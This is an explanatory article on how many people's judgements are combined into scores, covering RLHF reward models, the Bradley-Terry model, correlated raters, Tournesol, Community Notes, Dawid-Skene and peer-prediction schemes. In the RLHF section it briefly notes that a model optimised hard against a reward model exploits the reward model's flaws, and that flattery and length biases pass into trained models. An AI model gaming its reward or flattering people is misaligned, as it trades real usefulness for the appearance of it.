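# Crowd-sourced scoring of content and AI training signals: how human judgements are collected, combined and protected from manipulation

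## What it means to combine many people's judgements into one score

Crowd-sourced scoring collects judgements from many people and combines them into one result. The result may be a score for a video, a decision to publish a correction under a social media post, a choice of which charity gets a delivery of food, or a number that an AI model is trained to increase. The average star rating on a shopping site is the most familiar example and one of the simplest.

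A *rater* is a person who gives a judgement, but a website can only count accounts, so one person with several accounts may count as several raters. An *item* is whatever the rater judges, such as a video, a note, a possible recipient or an AI model's answer. A *judgement* is one reply about one or more items, such as "four stars", "helpful", or "the left video is better than the right one". The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns all the judgements into one score, ranking or decision. Averaging, majority voting and a neural network fitted to a million comparisons are all aggregation rules, though people seldom describe the last one that way.

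### How judgements train a language model

A language model first trained on internet text simply continues the text it is given. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn such a model into an assistant, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each rater prefers, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each answer a single score, usually under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about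 88%. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them without raters needing to read them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates people's opinions, optimising hard for its scores tends to exploit its flaws, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

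RLHF is now one of several stages of training. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. They still use human preferences where no such check exists, as with tone or which of two poems is better. AI models also supply much of the feedback, mainly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one comparison costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI data are biased with little noise.

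### Three aims that call for different rules

People who build these systems want at least three different things from a crowd, and a rule that works for one can fail badly for another.

Some questions put to raters have a factual answer, such as whether a headline is true, and each rating is an attempt to measure it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups of lay people rated headlines well enough to predict the majority verdict of professional fact-checkers. When two raters disagree about such a question, at least one of them is wrong. The rule for combining ratings should make these errors cancel out, and it can reasonably give more weight to people with a better record.

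412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that can use it. Delivering to the nearest organisation keeps the drive short, but one farther away may need the food more. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff how to strike the balance. A volunteer who wants short trips and a recipient who wants food to go where people are poorest have different preferences, and neither is mistaken. Their views therefore can't be weighted by past accuracy, and 412 Food Rescue needs a fair compromise between them.

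Finding a compromise can be difficult even with only three raters and three options. Suppose one rater ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings entirely avoids this kind of problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) concludes that designers must let the group's choice between A and B depend partly on how people rank other options, to avoid handing power to a dictator, a small clique or people with a veto. Many rules do this, but they can produce different winners, so somebody has to choose among the rules on grounds other than logic.

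The remaining aim is to find what opposing groups both accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ranked written statements by approval across groups expected to disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) call this bridging and contrast it with social media platforms' usual practice of ranking posts by the clicks, likes and reshares they are likely to attract.

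Bridging can reverse the ranking that a plain count gives. Suppose 60 raters belong to one camp and 40 to the other. A partisan statement gets approval from 54 raters in the first camp and 6 in the second, for a total of 60. A milder statement gets approval from 33 and 24, for a total of 57, so the partisan statement wins on a plain count. But if the rule ranks each statement by its approval rate in whichever camp likes it less, the milder one wins by 55% to 15%.

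The different aims of combining judgements are easy to confuse. Standard RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. That works well on tasks where people largely agree. But when raters from different backgrounds disagree about what an acceptable answer is, fitting a single reward model settles a dispute over values, possibly without anyone having decided how it should be settled. Bridging can likewise lead people to confuse acceptability with truth. Agreement between opposing groups is decent evidence that a statement is broadly acceptable but weaker evidence that it is true, because both groups can share a false belief and a true statement can offend one of them.

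### Why more raters help, and when they stop helping

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a famous argument for relying on crowds to answer questions of fact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that one rater being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Then the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as raters join (counting only odd numbers of raters, to avoid ties).

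Eleven raters who are each right only 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such raters do so about 98% of the time. The figure for eleven raters is the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct votes. Combining votes reduces accuracy when raters are more often wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is correct only about 25% of the time, and a bigger crowd does worse.

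In practice, the independence assumption fails. One standard way to study this is to add an "opinion leader" who sways the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into ordinary measures of correlation. In a simple version, each rater repeats a popular commentator's view half of the time, at random, and otherwise judges alone. The commentator is right 60% of the time, as is each rater when judging alone. Each rater is therefore still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right less often than it would be if everyone judged independently.

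| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent raters | Majority correct, raters who copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

Suppose the raters are all influenced by the same commentator. When the commentator is right, each rater is right with probability 80%, and the majority is nearly always right. When the commentator is wrong, that probability drops to 30%, and the majority is wrong too. Even a huge number of these ratings therefore tells us little beyond what the commentator thinks.

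A little copying does much less harm. If raters copy less than one time in six, each is still right more than half the time even when the commentator is wrong, so a large enough crowd still reaches the right answer. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews general results consistent with this, in which strong positive correlation can keep a majority from ever becoming nearly certain to be right, but weaker dependence does not necessarily do so.

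Raters can also make the same mistake without copying one another, for example if all eleven have seen the same misleading video clip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that secret voting stops votes from influencing one another but still leaves them correlated, because voters share evidence, language, concepts and even the heat of the room. The entry rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible and keeps only the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

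There is a handy formula for the damage. If k raters have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent raters. In the copying example r is 0.25, so the eleven raters are worth about three. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families, all released in 2024 or 2025, acting as judges. Their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8% alone. On 51 of the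 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, where independence would predict fewer than one such question.

These judges were AI models. The same formula applies to human raters, though their correlation on another task could be higher or lower. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges, so the number of judges alone is poor evidence that a score is reliable.

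### What can go wrong with raters

Four threats come up in nearly every system of this kind: careless raters, biased raters, fake accounts, and raters who exaggerate or coordinate.

Some raters click without reading, or tire after a couple of hundred comparisons. Their answers are close to random, which weakens the signal without favouring any answer, and a crowd's combined score can tolerate a good deal of this noise. Dropping raters who keep disagreeing with the majority is an obvious remedy, but it also removes people who honestly hold a minority view.

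Biased raters may be trying hard, but they err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery among the known biases in AI training, and warns that they pass easily into the finished model. On social media, the bias is often political. Wojcik and colleagues worried that large groups of users would rate misleading notes as helpful whenever the notes matched their beliefs.

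In a *Sybil attack*, one person runs many fake accounts. If each account gets one vote, someone with a thousand accounts gets a thousand votes. In the formula above, these accounts are raters with a correlation of 1. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in a single year.

Raters who exaggerate are real, separate people who pay attention and have worked out how the rule responds to their scores. Suppose nine raters give a video 60 out of 100 and a tenth sincerely thinks it deserves 50. If the scores are averaged, an honest answer gives 59 and an answer of 0 gives 54, which is closer to 50, so the tenth rater gains by lying. The median, the middle value when the scores are put in order, is 60 in both cases. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their own judgement. Such rules are scarce. Allan Gibbard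 and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when voters submit rankings and three or more outcomes are possible, every rule without an element of chance either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking.

Coordination is harder still, since each member of an organised group may look like an ordinary rater with an opinion. An early version of the note-rating system that Wojcik and colleagues worked on recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Outside researchers showed that this rule was vulnerable to coordinated abuse, because even a high threshold gives little protection when most of the people rating a note are on the same side. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues note that no algorithm can protect a system when the majority of its data sources are malicious.

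### From question to result

Dividing a scoring system into five steps helps show where each threat enters. The designers *ask* raters for something, such as a star rating or a comparison. They *model* each rater, turning scattered answers into a set of scores that can cover items the rater never saw. They *weight* the raters, perhaps giving less influence to an account that could be fake. They *combine* the weighted scores with an aggregation rule, and then somebody *uses* the result to rank videos, publish a note or train a model. Real systems divide the work differently. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes software with six modules, built to run one such system.

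Tournesol, the platform that runs on Solidago, asks volunteers which of two YouTube videos should be recommended more widely and turns their answers into public scores. Community Notes lets users of the social network X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. WeBuildAI, the framework behind the food-donation example, has each stakeholder build a computer model of their priorities, and those models vote on who receives a donation.

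Tournesol and WeBuildAI model each rater separately before combining the results. Standard RLHF trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, so modelling and combining happen together, and a person's weight depends largely on how many comparisons they happened to label.

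## What raters are asked, and how their answers become scores

The simplest question for a rater is whether they approve of an item, as with a like button. With a star rating, raters grade the item on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, they see two items and choose the better one, and in some systems they also say how much better it is.

One way to compare these formats is by how many bits of information each answer can carry. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The most an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies.

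| Question | Possible answers | Most information per answer | Work for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2 | 1 bit | One click on one item |
| Five stars | 5 | 2.3 bits | One grade for one item |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit | Weigh two items against each other |
| Comparison with a strength, in 21 steps | 21 | 4.4 bits | Weigh two items and judge the size of the difference |

These figures are maximums, and star ratings often fall far short of theirs. If nearly every good film gets five stars, the ratings can't separate the best from the merely good, which is a serious problem for a recommender that only needs the top 1%. Star ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. Hoang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Tournesol, worried that a mathematics video reviewed by very rigorous reviewers would get a worse reliability score than a video on another topic reviewed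 by less demanding ones.

In a comparison, the same person judges both items, so their strictness cancels out. But comparisons alone can't show whether an item is good enough to publish, because someone comparing two terrible videos may give the same answer as someone comparing two superb ones. Comparisons are also slow. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and ranking the items takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers even if nobody makes a mistake.

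### Asking for both ratings and comparisons

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published studies of ratings and comparisons favour comparisons, but it proposes using both. Its model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the neutral point of the scale. The model estimates that item's score along with all the others, so ratings and comparisons both contribute to a single set of scores.

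They tested the idea on simulated data, with 100 items whose true scores they knew and a fixed amount of rater effort. When a rating and a comparison took the same effort and all items mattered equally, how they divided the effort between the two made hardly any difference, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

They then made the setting more like a recommender system. A comparison now used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items had much higher true scores than the rest, and errors about the top items counted most. The simulated raters gave ratings first, and the software used these to pick promising items for the comparisons. Splitting the budget between ratings and comparisons now gave the best results throughout. In the most striking case, the correlation between estimated and true scores (weighted towards the top items) rose from about 0.6 with either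 format alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget did about equally well.

I would not read much into the exact figures.

The largest gain came with a budget large enough for a thousand yes-or-no ratings of every item, but Fageot and colleagues concede that nobody will independently rate the same item over and over. The comparisons-only runs had no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing better pairs. The cost ratios were also assumed, since no humans took part. It is still plausible that the gain arises because cheap ratings quickly sort good items from bad and comparisons then separate the best ones.

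### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters contradict one another and sometimes themselves, so their comparisons rarely produce a consistent ranking. The usual way to turn the comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

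One derivation, which the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1955, starts from odds. The odds of A over B are the probability that a rater prefers A divided by the probability that they prefer B, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Good assumed that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds of A over B are 2 and the odds of B over C are 3, the odds of A over C are 6.

Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

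log odds(A over C) = log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C)

Now pick C as a reference and define every item's score s as the logarithm of its odds over C. Rearranging the equation shows that the log odds of A over B are simply s(A) − s(B). Converting the odds back into a probability gives the model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

A gap of 1 means odds of e (about 2.72) to 1, or a 73% chance. Adding the same number to every score does not change the odds, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

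Suppose raters compare three videos, with 100 comparisons for each pair. They prefer A to B 73 times and B to C 73 times. Those results alone would give A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. The gap between A and C would be 2, so A should beat C about 88 times. If A wins only 80 times, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The standard method, maximum likelihood, is to choose the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

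| Pair | Actual wins for the first video | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73 | 69 |
| B against C | 73 | 69 |
| A against C | 80 | 84 |

The fitted scores are 0.82, 0 and −0.82. Each prediction is off by four, but the model correctly predicts A's total of 153 wins. Maximum likelihood always matches each item's total wins.

The assumption about odds can be wrong. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 73 to 27, every video has 100 wins, so the model gives all three the same score and treats a real circular preference as noise. A model with a different curve wouldn't fix this, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, usually gives very similar results.

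A more practical problem is that scores can become infinite. If A wins every comparison, a higher score for A always fits the data better, so there is no best finite score. Avoiding this requires that, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A single rater's answers often don't meet this condition. In 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users and over 190,000 comparisons, or roughly 19 per user, spread over more than 35,000 videos.

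### Tournesol's slider

On Tournesol, contributors choose which two videos to compare and move a slider towards the one they favour. They can also open the comparison from YouTube with a browser extension. The slider originally ran from 0 to 100. In Solidago, answers run from −10 to 10, with negative numbers favouring the first video and 0 meaning no preference. In November 2024 the developer GresilleSiffle added buttons for phones, where the strongest answer is 2 instead of 10.

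Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity and entertainment. Hoang and colleagues predict in the founding paper that most people will judge by the names of these criteria without reading the definitions. A reliability score may therefore mean something slightly different for each rater.

The slider has 21 positions as a compromise between precision and simplicity. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) reports that error fell as the number of positions rose in simulations with 500 items. But the simulated raters used every position consistently, and real people may not distinguish a 6 from a 7 as reliably.

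### Turning slider answers into scores

The generalised Bradley-Terry model extends the original to answers that show how strongly a rater prefers one item over another. Its designers have to specify only how answers would be distributed if two items were equally good. Solidago assumes that every answer from −10 to 10 would then be equally likely. This is strange, since most people would presumably leave the slider near the middle. Fageot and colleagues list alternatives that favour the middle, but leave open how the choice affects scores in general.

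When the items differ in quality, the model tilts this distribution. Divide the answer by 10 and count it as positive when it favours the better item. The model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(answer × gap), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the slider is continuous, a gap of 1 still means exactly a 73% chance that the rater favours the higher-scoring item. The average answer is

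coth(gap) − 1/gap

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. On the ten-point scale this comes to 3.1 for a gap of 1, 5.4 for a gap of 2 and 8.0 for a gap of 5. It approaches 10 but never reaches it.

To find a rater's scores, Solidago minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the answers. For an answer r, with d standing for the first item's score minus the second's, one comparison contributes

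ln(sinh(d) / d) + r × d / 10

where sinh(d) is (e^d − e^−d) / 2. The first term grows as the two scores move apart, whichever is higher. The second term falls as the gap grows in the direction the rater chose, because r is negative when the rater favours the first item. For a single comparison, the two terms balance where the model's average answer equals the rater's actual answer. An answer of −10 has no such balancing point, so one slider pushed to the end would send the gap to infinity.

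A *prior*, which is an assumption about the scores made before seeing any answers, prevents this. The prior here is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 0. Solidago applies it by adding 0.01 times the sum of the rater's squared scores to the loss, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7. This penalises extreme scores and ensures that there is exactly one best set of scores.

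If a rater has compared only two videos and pushes the slider all the way towards the first, the videos get scores of 5 and −5. If they push it halfway, the scores are only 0.86 and −0.86. Doubling the answer multiplies the scores almost sixfold, so someone who habitually uses the ends of the slider gets far more spread-out scores than a cautious rater with the same opinions. Solidago adjusts raters' scales in a later step.

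The prior also limits the damage from a misclick. Fageot and colleagues prove that adding or changing one comparison can move a rater's scores by only a bounded distance, measured in a straight line across all the rater's scores. At Tournesol's settings the bound is about 283 points, which is a very weak guarantee given that a maximum answer in the example above produces scores of only 5 and −5.

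### Reading uncertainty from the likelihood

A score based on one comparison deserves less confidence than one based on fifty. Solidago, described by Hoang and colleagues, measures a score's uncertainty by holding the rater's other scores fixed and moving that score up or down until the part of the loss that comes from the answers has risen by 1. The observed answers are then 1/e, or about 37%, as likely as they were at the fitted score. The distance moved is the uncertainty, and it can differ between the two directions.

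In the two-video example, the halfway answer gives the first video a score of 0.86, with an uncertainty of 2.6 downwards and 4.5 upwards. One moderate answer therefore leaves doubt about which video the rater would favour next time. With the slider at the end, the score is 5, with an uncertainty of 6.3 downwards and infinity upwards. The upward uncertainty is infinite because raising the score further only improves the fit.

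Solidago later gives uncertain scores less influence on the public result. But its method for estimating uncertainty can understate it, because it moves one score at a time. If a rater has compared A and B many times but neither with anything else, the comparisons establish the gap between them but not their position relative to other videos. The likelihood also can't show that a rater misunderstood the question, so someone who makes the same mistake in fifty comparisons gets a precise but wrong score.

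### Monotonicity

A scoring method is *monotone* if a judgement in an item's favour never lowers that item's score. Raters would expect this, and without it, those who want an item to do well may have reason to stay silent or lie.

When answers have a strength, the definition should require only that A's score not fall when a rater strengthens an existing answer in A's favour or adds a new one of maximum strength. A weaker new answer can reasonably lower A's score. Suppose a rater's other comparisons already put A two points above B, so that the model's average answer would be 5.4 in A's favour. If the rater now compares them directly and favours A by only 3, A's score falls because the answer suggests a smaller gap. With yes-or-no comparisons, every win has maximum strength, so the simple definition is enough.

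The generalised Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian prior meets this requirement. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) explain why by likening scores to temperatures and comparisons to heat pumps. Strengthening A's win over B pumps heat from B to A. Some of that heat leaks to items the rater has compared with A, but the leak can't leave A colder than it started.

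The basic model gives a score of 0 to every item the rater has never compared, which is not much use when a typical user has compared a few dozen videos out of 35,000. A model can instead learn to score these items from features such as a video's topic or length, much as WeBuildAI learns each participant's priorities from facts about possible recipients. In a linear model, an item's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight.

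Suppose videos A and B differ only in their minutes of advertising, one in A and two in B, and all weights start at 0. If a rater prefers A, the model can fit this preference only by giving advertising a negative weight, say −0.5 per minute. A's score drops to −0.5 and B's to −1, while video C, which has no advertising, stays at 0. As a result, the rater's preference for A over B puts A below C, which the rater never mentioned.

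This may be a sensible guess about the rater's taste, since someone who dislikes advertising may well prefer C, but it is an awkward way to count votes, because a rater who wanted A to be recommended would have done better not to answer. The gap between A and B did move in the right direction, which is a weaker property called pairwise monotonicity. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a broad family of methods, including some used to train language models, has this property for small changes.

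Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues prove that a model can generalise and still be fully monotone if its features have the right structure. In their main example, each video's score has two parts, one shared by its whole YouTube channel and one specific to the video. If a rater prefers A to B and both come from the same channel, the shared part cancels out and A's own part rises. If they come from different channels, the comparison pushes up both A's own part and its channel's part. Other videos on A's channel can then score higher even if the rater has never seen them.

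The general theorem covers *diffusion embeddings*, where an embedding is the list of numbers that describes an item's features. The test for one uses a table of the overlap between every pair of items, calculated by multiplying their matching features and adding up the results. The same positive number is added to each diagonal entry, and the table is then inverted as a matrix. Whatever positive number is used, every off-diagonal entry of the inverse must be zero or negative, and every row must have a positive sum. The channel example passes for every positive number, while the advertising example fails for small ones.

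This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some features that don't meet it still give monotonicity, though random features often don't. In simulations with up to 15 items, monotonicity became much rarer as items outnumbered features, as they normally do on a large platform. Giving each item a part of its own, as in the channel model, helped considerably. But the larger that part is, the less we can learn from a comparison about items that nobody has compared.

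In a simulation with 20 items, channel information also let the model reach a given error with far fewer comparisons. The simulated scores depended partly on the channel, so the gain on a real platform would depend on how consistent its channels are.

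## Estimating which raters are reliable when the right answer is unknown

A rater can make fifty consistent comparisons and still be wrong. Usually nobody knows the correct answers, which is why the organiser is asking a crowd. Without an answer key, the organiser can still check the raters against one another.

### The Dawid-Skene method

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how reliable raters are without knowing the right answers. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) recounts that they wanted to combine several doctors' diagnoses. Their method assumes that every item has one true label, that raters err independently of one another, and that each rater has a fixed table of error rates, often called a confusion matrix. For a yes/no question, the table needs only two numbers: how often the rater says yes when the truth is yes, and how often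 the rater says yes when the truth is no.

The algorithm starts with neither the true labels nor the tables, so it alternates between estimating each from the other, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) sets out. It first assigns provisional labels, usually by majority vote, and fills in the tables by counting as if those labels were correct. It then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each label is, updates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the numbers settle.

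Suppose three raters say whether each of ten headlines is misleading, and Ann happens to be right about all ten.

| Headlines | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |
| 7 and 8 | no | yes | no | no |
| 9 and 10 | no | no | yes | no |

The majority is wrong about headline 5. The first round nevertheless takes the majority's labels as the truth, and counting gives these tables:

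| Rater | Says yes when the label is yes | Says yes when the label is no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ben | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Cleo | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Ben and Cleo say yes rather freely, so a yes from either of them is weak evidence. The algorithm now recalculates headline 5, where Ann said no and the others said yes. If the headline is misleading, the chance of those three answers is 1/5 × 4/5 × 4/5, or 0.128. If it isn't, the chance is 5/5 × 2/5 × 2/5, or 0.160. Five headlines carry each label, so the two possibilities start equally likely, and the probability that headline 5 is not misleading is 0.160 / (0.128 + 0.160), or 56%. Only this headline's label changes. A second round raises the probability to 67%, and later rounds push it towards 100%.

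The algorithm had no correct answers to check against, but it could still identify Ann as the most reliable rater because she agreed with each of the others on six headlines, while Ben and Cleo agreed with each other on only four.

With many items, the gain over a majority vote can be large. If Ann is right 95% of the time and the other two 65% each, the majority is right about 85% of the time. Someone who knew those rates would always follow Ann and be right 95% of the time, and the algorithm gets close to this once it has enough answers. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that the finished method is a weighted vote. For a rater who is equally accurate on both labels, the weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which is 2.9 at 95% and 0.6 at 65%, so it takes five of the weaker raters to outvote Ann.

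Ten headlines are too few to justify the algorithm's estimate that Ann is infallible. The problem grows with the number of possible labels, because a full table for ten labels has 90 free numbers per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets and describes simpler versions, the simplest of which gives each rater a single accuracy.

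### When raters share an error

Swapping yes and no in all the estimated labels, and changing the tables to match, gives a model that fits the raters' answers exactly as well as before. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. Starting from the majority vote resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the crowd is mostly right. If most doctors misread the same shadow on a scan, the model will rate the one who reads it correctly as error-prone.

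Copying can reduce accuracy even when the copiers are a minority. Suppose four honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and three others all copy one source that is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 69% of the time, because the honest raters outvote the copiers whenever all four agree. But over many items, each copier matches the majority's label 90% of the time, and each honest rater only 64%. The algorithm therefore treats the copiers as three independent experts and gives them a combined weight of 6.6, against 2.3 for the four honest raters. The copied source then decides every label, and accuracy drops to 60%, as it would if one person controlled all three accounts.

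Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012), in *Rating through Voting*, designed a weighting scheme to resist collusion. A rater's trust is the total support that the community gives to all the answers the rater has chosen, and votes count in proportion to trust raised to a power. A group that floods one film with ratings can therefore lose to a smaller number of other raters if its members have earned little trust elsewhere. In their experiments, powers below 1.5 gave too little protection, and they settled on 2. They concede that higher powers increasingly marginalise honest raters who agree less often with the community. Community Notes faces the same trade-off when it filters out raters whose past ratings match final outcomes poorly.

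### Test questions and repeated questions

A more direct check is to mix in some items whose answers the organiser already knows. However, a short test that stops nearly all the guessers also excludes many decent raters. With ten yes/no test questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who answers at random passes about 5% of the time, but a rater who is right 80% of the time fails about 32% of the time.

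*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a November 2024 trial in which the Pew Research Center asked 11,114 Americans recruited online four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

Removing these people cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions from 7% to 1%. Some of that drop is expected because the test catches people who say yes to everything. The quality of written answers is a fairer measure, and the share of problematic ones fell only from 12% to 7%. A commercial screening service reduced that share to 5% but flagged nearly half of all respondents.

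Checking identity worked less well. When Mercer kept only people whose name and address matched a voter file, the share who habitually answered yes rose to 12%. Many careful respondents had declined to give their details, and some careless ones had given details that matched.

Test questions work best for factual tasks, because matters of taste have no correct answer. Even on factual tasks, a rater who answers every test question correctly can still lie about an item they care about.

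Organisers can test a rater's consistency without knowing the right answer by asking the same question twice. In a pairwise comparison they can also swap the two items, so that someone who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves every time. But a rater whose judgements are consistently biased passes easily, as does anyone who remembers their first answer, and some honest raters will fail because they change their minds.

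Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from human feedback data. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The change doesn't prove that the new labels are better, but it does mean that the choice of cutoff for removing raters can affect what a model learns to treat as harmful.

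### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

Another approach is to reward honest work. Rewarding agreement alone fails because raters can earn the maximum by all saying yes to everything. Peer prediction, which dates from 2005, aims to reward only the agreement that comes from looking at the item. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version in which two raters gain a point when they agree on the same question and lose a point when one rater's answer to that question matches the other's answer to a different question.

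Suppose the truth is yes half of the time, honest raters are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| What both raters do | Match on the same question | Match across different questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy the same AI model, which says yes half of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

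The rule works against lazy answers, but it has a serious weakness. As the last row shows, two raters who copy the same AI model earn more than two honest ones.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by having the organiser also put the questions to an AI model. The organiser must then choose a penalty question that its model answered the same way as the bonus question. If the raters' model answers exactly as the organiser's does, copiers match 100% of the time on both questions and score 0. Honest raters still score about 0.15 if the model is right 70% of the time, because they share information about the truth that the model lacks.

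In tests on two sets of subjective labels and five AI models, the conditions for catching simple cheats, who copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly, held when the organiser had the same model as the cheats. The stricter conditions needed to stop raters who look at both their own judgement and the AI's before choosing what to report generally did not hold. Zhang and colleagues simulated the cheating, so we don't yet know how well the rule works on people who know about it. Honest raters with unusual taste will also earn less, because they match few peers.

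Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, and raters earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% of raters say yes, and on average raters predict that 75% will. "No" therefore got 35% against a predicted 25%, so its score is ln(35/25), or 0.34. The score for "yes" is ln(65/75), or −0.14. People who know about Harrisburg tend to expect that others won't, while people who don't know rarely expect much disagreement, so the correct answer gets a larger share than raters predicted.

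Prelec argues that raters should expect to score best by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Each rater should therefore expect their own view to be more common than the crowd predicts. The proof assumes a large crowd of raters who start from shared beliefs, update them rationally and expect others to be honest. Real raters may do none of this, and few would understand the formula. A coordinated group could also game the scoring by giving the same answer and predicting that it will be rare, although its members would lose some of the reward for accurate predictions.

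### When disagreement is not an error

All of these checks treat at least some disagreement as a defect, which is hard to defend when one group finds a joke harmless and another finds it insulting. If eight raters in ten belong to the first group, Dawid-Skene will estimate a high false-alarm rate for the other two and discount their ratings, and more data will only make that estimate more certain.

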